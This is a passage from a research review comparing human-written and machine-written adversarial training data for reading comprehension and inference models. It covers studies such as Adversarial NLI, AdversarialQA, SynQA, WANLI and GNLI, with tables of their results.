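Ordinary data produced the best model for the first four rounds. Its benefits then levelled off while the adversarial data continued to help, so a developer who stopped after two or three rounds would have chosen the wrong data to collect. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data written against the unchanging model scored between the two.

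Some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, the model the workers had attacked. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with the third group's hypotheses and 83.1% with the ordinary ones. That is 16% fewer errors, a smaller improvement than RoBERTa's.

This result answers part of the objection that Kaushik and colleagues raised. Adversarial data can beat ordinary data on a non-adversarial test if collection goes on long enough. But the test covered the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two out-of-domain tests, MultiNLI and HANS, the three trained models and the model they started from all scored about the same. Thousands of sentences about ten paragraphs may be too narrow to teach a model much about other texts, whoever writes them. Wallace and colleagues argued that the same method would produce more general gains with many more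 paragraphs, but their experiment could not test this.

### Whether the cycle can continue

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) suggests through mathematical analysis that extra rounds may stop helping quite early. The analysis assumes that writers can find a representative sample of the current model's errors, and that developers mix these with the earlier data and train a new model. Each new model gets at most a small share ε of its own training mixture wrong. After three rounds, the developers combine the three models' answers by vote.

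The vote is wrong only when at least two models make the same mistake, which is rare because each later model has trained on the earlier ones' errors. If the starting data resemble the real task, the vote's error is of order ε². When ε is 10%, for example, the error is 1% times some constant. However, Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases more rounds never reduce the error below that order, because newer models can forget what earlier ones learned.

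This is a worst-case result, so real collections need not stall after three rounds, although the researchers also saw stalling in simulations on two popular datasets. Wallace and colleagues' model, which worked alone rather than in a vote, kept improving long after the third round, but its progress was slowing by the twentieth.

Wrong labels cause more trouble as models improve. If 2% of examples have a wrong label and the model makes real errors on another 10%, one in six of its apparent failures is a labelling mistake. If training cuts the real errors to 1%, that share rises to two in three, and a developer who collects only failures will mostly be teaching the model wrong answers. Shirali and colleagues proved that this kind of collection drifts towards mislabelled examples. Careful label checking therefore becomes more important with each round, and it may be one reason the 20-round experiment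 worked.

### The dispute over out-of-domain gains

A second randomised comparison contradicts the first. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also randomly assigned crowdworkers to write reading comprehension questions with or without a model to beat. Three people checked every question, which left 2,000 valid ones in each group. The researchers trained ELECTRA on each set and tested it on the same twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used.

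This time, training on the adversarial questions gave the higher average score for word overlap with the right answer, 58.8 against 52.0 for the ordinary questions. The adversarial set scored clearly higher on most of the twelve tests and about the same on SQuAD. The largest gains were 20 points on SearchQA, a trivia dataset, and 15 on DROP, but the average gap would still exceed five points without SearchQA. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets, the scores rose to 60.1 and 56.1.

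The opposite results could have several causes:

- **Few successful attacks.** The target was a version of ELECTRA that earlier adversarial data, some of it machine-written, had made much harder to fool. Only 1.86% of the adversarial group's questions were valid and beat it, compared with 0.63% of the ordinary group's. The training set therefore resembled the "random" set much more than the "fooled" one.
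- **Better checking.** Kaushik and colleagues checked about a fifth of their questions, while Bartolo and colleagues checked all of them.
- **Smaller training sets.** Bartolo and colleagues suggested that adversarial questions help most when data are scarce, because they are more varied. Wallace and colleagues found the reverse, with ordinary data ahead while the sets were small.
- **Chance.** The first study averaged ten training runs and reported how much they varied. The second gave one score per test and no measure of variation.

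The first two differences fit the other evidence best. In the first study, removing the selection for success closed most of the gap with ordinary data, reducing it from 5.9 points to 1.3 for RoBERTa. Complete checking might account for some of the rest, but probably not for all of a seven-point advantage in the other direction. No trial has varied the amount of checking while holding everything else fixed.

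The evidence supports asking people to try to fool the model, checking all their examples, and keeping the valid ones, including those the model got right. There is less support for expecting general improvement from keeping only the successful attacks. Whether the data helps or hurts on unfamiliar material, and by how much, depends on details of how it was collected.

### Results with newer language models

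BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are much smaller than today's models, and a stronger model may have less to gain from this kind of training. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that even the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored below 70% on the third round of Adversarial NLI when given only a few worked examples. The human-written test had remained difficult for five years, longer than HellaSwag, which was released the same year.

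Later models nevertheless did well on it without training on adversarial data. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, trained Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 ordinary SNLI examples. It scored 73%, 64% and 61% on the three rounds, compared with 74%, 49% and 44% for RoBERTa trained on the adversarial data. On the two harder rounds, general progress in language models raised scores more than the human-written adversarial data had for RoBERTa, although Gemini may have seen some of this public dataset in its original training.

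Extra training on one narrow dataset can also make such models worse. On a group of difficult out-of-domain tests, Gemini averaged 77% before the SNLI training and 66% after it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 65% to 60%. A trial with a modern model therefore has to compare the model before and after the extra training, as well as the two kinds of training data. This mattered less in 2021, because a model like BERT could not do the task at all until someone trained it.

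Stacey and colleagues also tested whether a model's failures make good training data. They replaced up to 1,500 of GPT-4o-mini's 10,000 training examples with SNLI examples it had got wrong. Its average score on the difficult tests was 59.4%, compared with 59.6% without the change, and its average on easier out-of-domain tests fell from 79.6% to 78.6%. Choosing more complex examples instead improved results on the difficult tests. This was not a trial of adversarial writing, because nobody wrote the SNLI examples to fool GPT-4o-mini, and some of the examples probably had wrong labels. The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that a model's failure on an example is a poor guide to that example's value for training.

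None of the human-writing trials included a group of examples written entirely by a machine. *Models in the Loop* came closest, with 18 further settings in which crowdworkers could accept, edit or reject machine-written suggestions. The trials compare people trying to fool a model with people who are not, on tasks with one right answer. They give no direct evidence about whether a language model could replace the writers, or about training a chat assistant to resist harmful requests.

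## Training experiments with machine-written questions

The most complete test of machine-written adversarial questions is *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a language model on questions that people had written to fool reading comprehension models, then had it write several hundred thousand more. They trained models on the new questions, with and without the human ones, and asked crowdworkers to try to fool the resulting models. Unless marked as percentages, scores from this study are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

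### AdversarialQA

The human-written questions came from AdversarialQA, the dataset that Bartolo and colleagues collected for *Beat the AI*. It has three parts, one written against BiDAF, one against BERT and one against RoBERTa. Each part has 10,000 training questions, 1,000 development questions and 1,000 test questions. The passages come from SQuAD, so the same Wikipedia text has both ordinary and adversarial questions. Crowdworkers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%.

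Questions that a stronger model got wrong were also harder for people. When three other crowdworkers tried each development and test question, at least one gave a matching answer to 88% of the BiDAF questions, 85% of the BERT questions and 83% of the RoBERTa questions. The researchers removed the questions that no one matched. They did not check every training question this way, so the training data is probably less clean. On the three final tests, one person's answers scored 78.5, 76.9 and 73.7, which are more realistic targets for a model than 100.

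### One passage through the pipeline

The pipeline has four steps, shown here with one of the study's own passages:

1. Choose a Wikipedia passage. This one is about the Master, a villain in the television series *Doctor Who*. Derek Jacobi reintroduced the character in the 2007 episode "Utopia", John Simm took over the role during that story, and Michelle Gomez later played a female version.
2. Pick phrases that could be answers. A classifier that has learned from the answers people highlighted in other passages scores every possible phrase up to a maximum length. One candidate here is "Derek Jacobi".
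3. Generate a question for each candidate. BART, a language model from 2019, reads the passage and the answer and writes a question to fit. In its best version, it had learned from AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions and 10,000 SQuAD questions.
4. Filter or relabel. Six RoBERTa models, trained from different random starts, answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, the program adopts their answer. If no two agree, it discards the question.

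The next table applies the fourth step to three questions that different versions of the generator wrote for the answer "Derek Jacobi". The questions are real, but the six models' answers are invented.

| Question | Six models' answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who re-introduced the character of the Master? | Derek Jacobi 5, John Simm 1 | Kept |
| Who played the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia"? | John Simm 4, Derek Jacobi 2 | Answer changed to John Simm |
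| Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor? | Michelle Gomez 3, Derek Jacobi 2, John Simm 1 | Answer changed to Michelle Gomez |

Both actors played the Master in that story, so the second question is ambiguous whichever label it has. The third is broken because Simm played the Master, not the Doctor. Relabelling would keep the question but give it another wrong answer. The rule is lenient, and it kept about 93% of the questions when the researchers used it alone. The final version also dropped candidate answers in which the classifier had little confidence.

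The choice of answers makes a large difference. People often highlight overlapping phrases, such as a stadium's name with and without its location, and the classifier can pick both. With 87,000 unfiltered questions per method, the classifier's answers led to a score of 45.6 on the BERT test, compared with 36.0 for a program that picked out only names, dates and similar items.

The researchers also checked 30 generated questions by hand for each of six versions of the generator. The version trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA had the highest share of valid questions, at 93%, followed by the version trained only on SQuAD, at 90%. For the four versions trained only on adversarial questions, the share was between 70% and 77%. These figures are rough because each is based on only 30 questions. A result of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 83%.

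All the questions were grammatical, but a typical fault was that a question did not match its answer, as with the third question in the table. Mismatches made up 30% of the questions from the generator trained on attacks on BiDAF. The generators had learned to produce harder kinds of question, but those that required combining information from the passage often did not match their answers. One example was "What is the first place mentioned?"

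### Synthetic questions on their own

The study makes two comparisons, one with models trained only on synthetic questions and one with models trained on synthetic and human questions together. The table below covers the first, and every row uses RoBERTa.

| Training data | Number of questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, SQuAD only | 87,599 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
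| Human, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 117,599 | 86.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic, human-chosen answers, no filtering | 87,598 | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Synthetic, full pipeline | 380,785 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |

On the BERT test, models trained on unfiltered synthetic questions scored 21.2 points lower than models trained on the combined human data, even though people had chosen the answers to the synthetic questions. They scored only slightly higher than models trained on ordinary SQuAD questions.

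The full pipeline narrowed the gaps to 2.2 points on the BiDAF test, 6.6 on the BERT test and 8.3 on the RoBERTa test, and it matched the human data on SQuAD. This took more than three times as many questions. The gap was largest on the questions that the strongest model had answered incorrectly, so the generator was probably worst at reproducing the hardest human-written adversarial questions.

Much of the improvement came from cleaning the data. RoBERTa scored 60.6, 43.4 and 34.9 on the three adversarial tests when trained on only 15,000 questions that had gone through the last step. With 87,000 unfiltered questions, it scored 58.6, 43.5 and 33.9, so the cleaned questions worked about as well as almost six times as many unfiltered ones. Stricter filtering did not help further. Keeping only questions that all six models answered as intended gave 54.6 on the BERT test, compared with 57.6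 for relabelling, presumably because it removed difficult questions along with faulty ones.

### Synthetic questions added to human ones

For the second comparison, the researchers trained a RoBERTa model, which they called SynQA, on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on all the human data from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. For an extended version, they added 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages. The scores are averages over six training runs.

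| Training data | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
| The same, after 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| The same, after about 1.8 million synthetic questions | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 |

With the better of the two versions on each test, synthetic data added 2.3, 4.1 and 4.9 points. These gains are useful, but the human adversarial questions had contributed far more, with 30,000 of them raising the score on the BERT test by 21.5 points. The best SynQA score on the BiDAF test is close to the 78.5 that one person achieved, but on the RoBERTa test the best score is still almost 16 points below the human one.

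Synthetic data also helped on some other kinds of text, improving results on nine of the twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used for their out-of-domain tests. The largest gain was 8.8 points on SearchQA, although the larger version lost about five points on TriviaQA. In a separate set of small tests for particular skills, such as distinguishing a person's job from their nationality, most of the improvement again came from human adversarial data, which cut the average failure rate from 34.3% to 22.4%. SynQA lowered it further to 20.7%, and the larger version lowered it to 19.3%.

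None of the four models was trained on a similar number of synthetic questions from a generator trained only on ordinary questions, so some of the gain may come from training on more questions, whatever their style.

The gains were also smaller for ELECTRA, at 0.4, 2.2 and 3.0 points in a single training run. ELECTRA trained on the human data alone scored about the same as RoBERTa with the synthetic data, so switching to a better model raised scores about as much as adding the synthetic questions.

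### A live test against crowdworkers

Scores on AdversarialQA measure how a model handles old attacks. To find out whether people could devise new ones, the researchers randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of the four models without telling them which. Each person wrote between five and 50 questions and earned a bonus for every one confirmed to have fooled the model. An expert checked all the questions that fooled a model. The researchers didn't check the rest, because all 50 in a sample were valid.

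| Model | People | Questions | Validated error rate, all questions | Validated error rate, average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| SynQA | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| SynQA, larger version | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The last column gives the main result. It averages each person's success rate so that a few people who write many questions cannot dominate. For example, if one person fools the model with 5 of 50 questions and another with 2 of 5, the overall rate is 7 in 55, or 13%, but the average of their rates (10% and 40%) is 25%.

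By this measure, synthetic data halved the error rate, from 17.6% to 8.8%. The effect is too large to be chance. If each question counts as an independent attempt, even the difference in the overall rates is more than five times its standard error, the amount chance alone typically moves a result. People attacking SynQA also spent longer on each question, 113 seconds instead of 96. At those rates, finding one valid failure took about 28 minutes, compared with ten for the model without synthetic data.

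The extra 1.5 million questions brought no benefit in the live test and changed the AdversarialQA scores by less than a point. The larger version's rate was 12.3%, better than 17.6% but worse than SynQA's. The extra data may have done no harm, because on the same rough calculation the difference between the two SynQA models is less than twice its standard error. Questions by the same person also tend to resemble one another, which further weakens the evidence for a difference.

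Some of the remaining failures are debatable. One question about Harvard was which faculty member worked in a field closely related to Lisa Randall's. The passage lists Randall and Roy Glauber as physicists and Alyssa Goodman as an astrophysicist. The official answer was Goodman, so SynQA's answer of Glauber was marked wrong. Such disputes are examples of the labelling problem that Shirali and colleagues analysed.

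### Amplifying human work

The generator learned from adversarial questions that people wrote, so the result does not show that a machine can replace those people. The study shows how much this mattered by comparing two generators, one trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and the other on the 10,000 AdversarialQA questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly. Each generator then wrote 87,598 questions for the same human-chosen answers, and the researchers trained a RoBERTa model on each set.

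| Generator learned from | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary questions | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| 10,000 questions that beat BiDAF | 80.4 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 |

Training on the second generator's questions added over ten points more on the two harder tests, although the hand check had found three times as many faults in them. Its only advantage was that it could imitate people who had already worked out how to fool a model. The pipeline also used human work elsewhere. The answer classifier was trained on phrases that people had highlighted, the six RoBERTa models were trained on labelled questions, and SynQA finished its training on the human data.

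The study therefore shows that a generator can make human adversarial data more useful. This helps developers who already have a dataset like AdversarialQA, because collecting more of the same may bring little improvement. RoBERTa's scores had begun to level off after 5,000 or 6,000 human adversarial questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only 0.5 points. The researchers did not try collecting new human questions against the improved model, though Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment suggests that such questions can stay useful for longer.

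### Question writers without human examples

Language models have improved greatly since BART, and several can now write difficult questions without human examples to imitate. The studies below do not settle whether these models can replace human question writers, because none compares a model trained on machine-written adversarial questions with a matching model trained on human-written ones.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used a single model in two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the Reasoner, it tries to answer without seeing the document. The researchers rewarded the Reasoner for correct answers and the Challenger for questions that the Reasoner got right about half the time. If the Reasoner answers correctly in a share p of its eight tries, the Challenger's reward is

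exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

This value equals 1 when four of the eight answers are correct, 0.82 when two are, 0.37 when one is and 0.04 when none is. A question earns almost no reward if the Reasoner always gets it wrong or always gets it right. The Reasoner learns little from a question it cannot answer, and such a question may also have a wrong answer key.

The questions became harder as training went on. An early version of the Challenger generated a question asking for the Moon's diameter, which is stated in the source passage about the Solar System. A later version used the same passage to generate a question about an alien moon at a different distance, asking how far away its star must be for a perfect eclipse. The researchers also tested a copy of the Reasoner frozen partway through training, and its success rate was 55% on the Challenger's earlier questions and 35% on later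 ones.

Training this way raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, from 35.8% to 44.9% on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning. When a much larger model wrote the questions without adapting to the Reasoner, the score rose to 43.0%. When the Challenger was rewarded solely for how often the Reasoner failed, the score rose to only 40.7%. This last result agrees with the trials of human-written data, where selecting for successful attacks often made the training data worse.

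The documents also mattered, since the model reached only about 41% without them. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier system, R-Zero, that generated questions without any source material and labelled them with its own answers. The accuracy of those labels fell from 79% to 63% as training continued. SPICE needs no human-written questions, but it does need 20,000 documents, which give its answer keys a source outside the model. *CasePlay* (2026) applies the same idea to medical case reports and has a separate judge score the quality of each question.

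Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, gave GPT-5 only the names of subjects, such as mathematics and chemistry. GPT-5 listed 1,179 topics and wrote doctoral-level problems on them. It and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, then discarded problems that looked unclear or wrongly answered, leaving 9,225. Before training on them, a version of Qwen3-4B solved 37.5% of these problems, compared with about 88% in three older synthetic datasets. The problems are difficult training data more than adversarial examples, because GPT-5 did not write them to exploit that model's particular mistakes.

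Training on CHIMERA gave scores an average of 2.5 points higher over seven tests than training on an equal-sized sample from OpenThoughts, an existing reasoning dataset. A single model wrote the worked solutions for both sets, so the difference came from the problems. But Zhu and colleagues class OpenThoughts as synthetic, so this is not a comparison with human-written data.

The study compared its machine-written problems with human ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. Language models ranked three problems at a time, one human-written and two machine-written, giving 3 points to the best and 1 to the worst. With o4-mini as the judge, GPT-5's problems averaged 2.67 and the human ones 1.14, so the human problem came last at least 86% of the time. But o4-mini had already approved every GPT-5 problem in the sample. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no part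 in that selection and gave similar scores (2.53 and 1.30), although it may have preferred a style common to language models. No people ranked the problems, and the study did not train a model on the human ones.

Using a model to check validity causes a related difficulty. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) reports that between 89% and 97% of the problems written by eight language models were valid, but "valid" means that a strong Qwen model could solve them. This standard excludes fair problems that the strong model can't solve, which are the kind an adversarial dataset needs. Human checks can reject far more questions. Kelly and colleagues kept fewer than half of their groups of human-written questions after people had solved and audited them.

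### A direct comparison with human questions

The closest comparison with human writers concerns test data. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading comprehension datasets, DROP (about quantities) and CondaQA (about negation). The instructions originally given to crowdworkers worked badly for the model, so the researchers had to revise their prompts several times. One of the researchers then judged 89% of the DROP questions and 73% of the CondaQA questions valid.

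Sixteen language researchers compared machine-written and human-written questions without knowing which was which. They judged slightly more of the machine-written questions valid (81% versus 78% for DROP, and 65% versus 58% for CondaQA).

The machine-written questions were easier than the human-written ones. On DROP, five language models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written questions. On CondaQA, the difference ranged from almost nothing to 14 points. Part of the gap is probably because DROP's writers had to produce questions that BiDAF could not answer, while GPT-4-Turbo was not asked to fool a model on either dataset. The results therefore show that valid questions can still be easy, but they do not show how well GPT-4-Turbo would have done if asked to fool a model.

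The machine-written questions also changed the ranking of models. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the human CondaQA questions and the highest on the machine-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions share patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. A person checking questions one at a time would not notice either problem.

Human-written questions are also becoming a less dependable standard. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024), writers found newer models harder to defeat and sometimes wrote ambiguous or subjective questions that confused people too. A comparison based only on the models' failures would overrate these questions.

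Sung and colleagues designed their score for adversarial datasets to avoid this. It uses people's and models' past answers to estimate how likely a skilled person and a skilled model are to get each question right, then subtracts the model's probability from the person's. The score is lower when expert humans disagree, a sign of ambiguity, and higher when the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. A positive score means the questions are still easier for people than for models.

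They scored four datasets, all written by people. Their own new dataset scored 0.31, and the trivia questions from *Trick Me If You Can* scored 0.13, after a sharp decline since 2020. A fact-checking dataset scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general knowledge questions, scored −0.21, so both had become easier for models than for people. To score well, machine-written questions would have to be easy for people as well as hard for models. Neither SPICE nor CHIMERA had people answer its questions.

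## Training experiments with machine-written inference and table data

Inference datasets allow a closer comparison between machine and human writers, because researchers often test models trained on them against Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. In one pair from the WANLI dataset, the premise is "1 percent of the seats were vacant", and the hypothesis, which follows from it, is "99 percent of the seats were occupied". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the pair, and people labeled it.

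### How GPT-3 and crowdworkers built WANLI

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, argued that crowdworkers reliably write correct examples but tend to repeat a few patterns. They therefore gave the writing to a language model and used people to judge the results:

1. Train RoBERTa on MultiNLI for five passes through the data, and record its confidence in the right label after each pass. Take the quarter of the examples on which that confidence varied most, 98,176 in all.
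2. Match each of these with four others that have the same label and that RoBERTa represents internally in a similar way. Such examples tend to share a type of reasoning, not a topic. The seats example came from a group in which two percentages add up to 100.
3. Show GPT-3 the five examples and have it write five more of the same kind. This gave 372,404 new examples.
4. Remove obvious failures, including 79,278 examples whose premise and hypothesis were the same. Of the rest, keep the half on which the saved versions of RoBERTa from the five passes varied most in their predictions.
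5. Have two crowdworkers review each example. They can revise the text or discard it, and they choose the label themselves.

WANLI's filter selects examples on which RoBERTa's answer is unstable, not wrong, so WANLI is not adversarial data in the strict sense. This may be an advantage because, as Stacey and colleagues point out, when a model's confident answer differs from the label, the label may be wrong.

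Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 examples. The researchers dropped an example if either worker wanted to discard it, which removed 9% and left 107,885 in the dataset. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the text, because many revisions made the example much simpler and brought back the usual annotation shortcuts. Revisions make up 3.5% of the final examples, a figure that understates how often individual workers changed something.

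The two workers who labelled each example often disagreed. On examples that neither had revised, their Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With WANLI's mix of labels, this corresponds to choosing the same label about three-quarters of the time. When the workers disagreed, the researchers picked one of the two labels at random. Two of the researchers labelled 80 of the disputed examples themselves and agreed on only 49% of them. In one disputed example, the premise reports that violent crime has fallen by "almost half", and the hypothesis says that it has not fallen by half. One worker thought the hypothesis followed from the premise, and the other thought the two contradicted each other.

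GPT-3 was worst at writing contradictions. The program had selected equal numbers of examples meant to have each label, but the workers labelled only 15% as contradictions, so they must have rejected that label for roughly half of the examples meant to have it.

### WANLI against human-written data

Liu and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa on different datasets. The table gives the accuracy on four of their tests.

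| Test | MultiNLI (393,000 examples) | Adversarial NLI (163,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics, chosen by experts | 68.5% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| HANS | 78.1% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| BIG-Bench inference tasks | 64.7% | 77.1% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 55.2% | 41.1% |

HANS tests whether a model wrongly assumes that a hypothesis follows because all its words appear in the premise. Its sentences come from templates, as Madaan and colleagues note, so their labels are reliable.

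The model trained on WANLI scored higher than the one trained on MultiNLI on all eight out-of-domain tests in the study, with about a quarter as many training examples. On Adversarial NLI, the MultiNLI model did no better than guessing. Training on WANLI raised the score by almost nine points, but training on human-written adversarial data raised it by 23.

The Adversarial NLI training data has an obvious advantage on its own test. On the other three tests, which match neither dataset, training on WANLI gave scores between seven and nine points higher than training on the human-written Adversarial NLI data. Adding WANLI to the Adversarial NLI training data produced similar gains on those three tests and raised the Adversarial NLI score from 55.2% to 56.6%.

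It is less clear why WANLI did so well. The choice of difficult examples does not fully explain it, because RoBERTa did worse on every test when trained on an equally large set of MultiNLI's most ambiguous examples than when trained on WANLI. The labelling was also unusually careful. Only 69 of 300 applicants passed the entrance test, and the researchers sent workers individual feedback. Rebuilding the dataset without one of its steps would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from GPT-3's writing and how much from the people who checked it.

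Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI lowered accuracy on MultiNLI's own development set from 90% to 80%. Training on both kept it at 90% but reduced the gains from WANLI on seven of the eight out-of-domain tests. Kiela and colleagues' advice to mix adversarial and ordinary data therefore suits a developer who cares about ordinary inputs and can accept smaller out-of-domain gains. WANLI also still contains annotation shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 42% of the time, above the 33% expected from guessing but below the 50% for a MultiNLI sample of the same size.

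### Rewriting questions about tables

Altering an existing question without changing its answer avoids the need for a new label. In *ROBUT*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on models that answer questions about tables. They hired 15 graduate students to rename columns, split, remove or add columns, and reword questions. When rewording a question, the students could see a small model's answer and tried to change it. A program also shuffled rows and columns. The researchers used the resulting 143,477 examples only for testing.

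To create training data, the researchers had GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code, imitate the students. Most prompts included five to ten worked examples, and the examples for column names came from the students' own work. For comparison, the researchers also used a rule-based method that reworded the questions with an older language model. The table shows the accuracy of two table-reading models, TAPAS and TAPEX, on questions about Wikipedia tables.

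| Test | TAPAS, no extra data | With rule-based data | With language-model data | TAPEX, no extra data | With rule-based data | With language-model data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 48.3% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 57.3% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Two or three changes at once | 32.0% | 33.1% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 42.3% |
| Question reworded, key words only | 38.6% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 49.2% | 51.0% | 52.4% |
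| Column split into several | 42.5% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 47.8% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

The language-model data worked better than the rule-based data on most kinds of change and did less harm on the original questions. The improvement was still modest. TAPAS got 44.5% of the questions in the second row right before they were altered, so the new data recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the changes.

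Zhao and colleagues also had two evaluators compare the students' examples with the language models', using 100 of each for every kind of change. The evaluators rated each example from 1 to 5 and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers count ties as wins for both sides, but the last three columns below list ties separately.

| Kind of change | Human versions rated 4 or more | Machine versions rated 4 or more | Human better | Machine better | Tied |
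|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column name replaced by a synonym | 95.5% | 90.0% | 48 | 31 | 21 |
| Column name abbreviated | 90.5% | 82.5% | 59 | 24 | 17 |
| Question reworded, key words only | 96.0% | 90.0% | 44 | 30 | 26 |
| Question reworded, whole sentence | 94.0% | 92.0% | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Column split into several | 90.0% | 63.5% | 78 | 10 | 12 |
| Column removed | 91.5% | 69.0% | 73 | 15 | 12 |
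| Column added | 92.0% | 70.0% | 65 | 17 | 18 |

The researchers call the machine and human versions comparable for column names and questions. The ratings support this for synonyms and reworded questions, although the evaluators still chose the human version more often. The evidence is weaker for abbreviations, and people were clearly better at changing the tables' contents. The researchers did not train a model on the students' versions, so the study can't show whether the machine versions are equally good for training.

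Some of the machine's rewrites changed the right answer. A question about districts created in "the 1900's" became one about the nineteenth century, and the rewrite of another left out the request for companies' stock codes. If such a question keeps its old answer, it becomes a mislabelled training example.

### Inference data without human labels

Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used language models to write and label examples in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*. One Google model wrote premises in 38 genres, from recipes to legal documents. A second, which the researchers had trained on MultiNLI, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. The resulting dataset, GNLI, has 684,929 examples, none of them generated to fool a target model.

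The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, and tested them on Adversarial NLI:

| Training data | T5 small (60 million parameters) | T5 large (770 million) | T5 XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 31.3% | 40.2% | 55.4% |
| GNLI | 33.0% | 45.7% | 57.9% |
| WANLI | 36.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial NLI | 48.3% | 63.6% | 73.4% |

GNLI did slightly better than MultiNLI but worse than WANLI, which is less than a sixth the size of GNLI. Human-written adversarial data did much better than all three. Adding GNLI to it made almost no difference for the two larger models and lowered the smallest one's score by ten points.

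The order changed on tests that resembled none of the training sets. Hosseini and colleagues tested the models on eleven datasets for judging whether a summary, reply or claim is consistent with its source, using a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect. T5 large averaged 84.7 after training on GNLI and 81.5 after training on Adversarial NLI. It averaged 82.2 after training on MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and WANLI combined, a set about as big as GNLI. T5 XXL averaged 85.8 with GNLI and 85.7 with the combined set. As with WANLI, the human adversarial data was clearly better only on its own test.

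A language model may also pass on its shortcuts to the data it writes. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Meta's freely downloadable Llama 2 to write examples in the style of MultiNLI. They then further trained copies of the same model on up to 73,080 of these unfiltered examples or on an equal number of real ones. Large enough synthetic sets improved MultiNLI scores about as much as the real data did. On HANS, the synthetic data usually helped less or did more harm than the real data, but it did not consistently make the models worse.

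The composition of the data helps to explain this. Hypotheses made up only of words from the premise were about twice as common in the synthetic data as in MultiNLI. But the hypothesis followed from the premise in 92% of those cases, compared with 90% in MultiNLI, so the misleading pattern was hardly any stronger. When the researchers built a synthetic set with no exceptions to the pattern, accuracy on the HANS items designed to expose it fell towards zero.

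Asking for harder examples seems to help. Stacey and colleagues replaced some of the 10,000 SNLI examples used to train GPT-4o-mini with examples the model had generated. Simple generated examples improved its results on the easier out-of-domain tests. Harder ones, with four-sentence premises and with hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise, also improved its results on the difficult tests, which include Adversarial NLI.

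The largest reported gains from fully automatic adversarial data are hard to trust. In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 4 model write hypotheses for SNLI premises. They kept roughly 6,000 of about 30,000 candidates, choosing those that a small RoBERTa model got wrong and three other language models labelled as intended. They report that training on these raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 75.0% to 81.0%.

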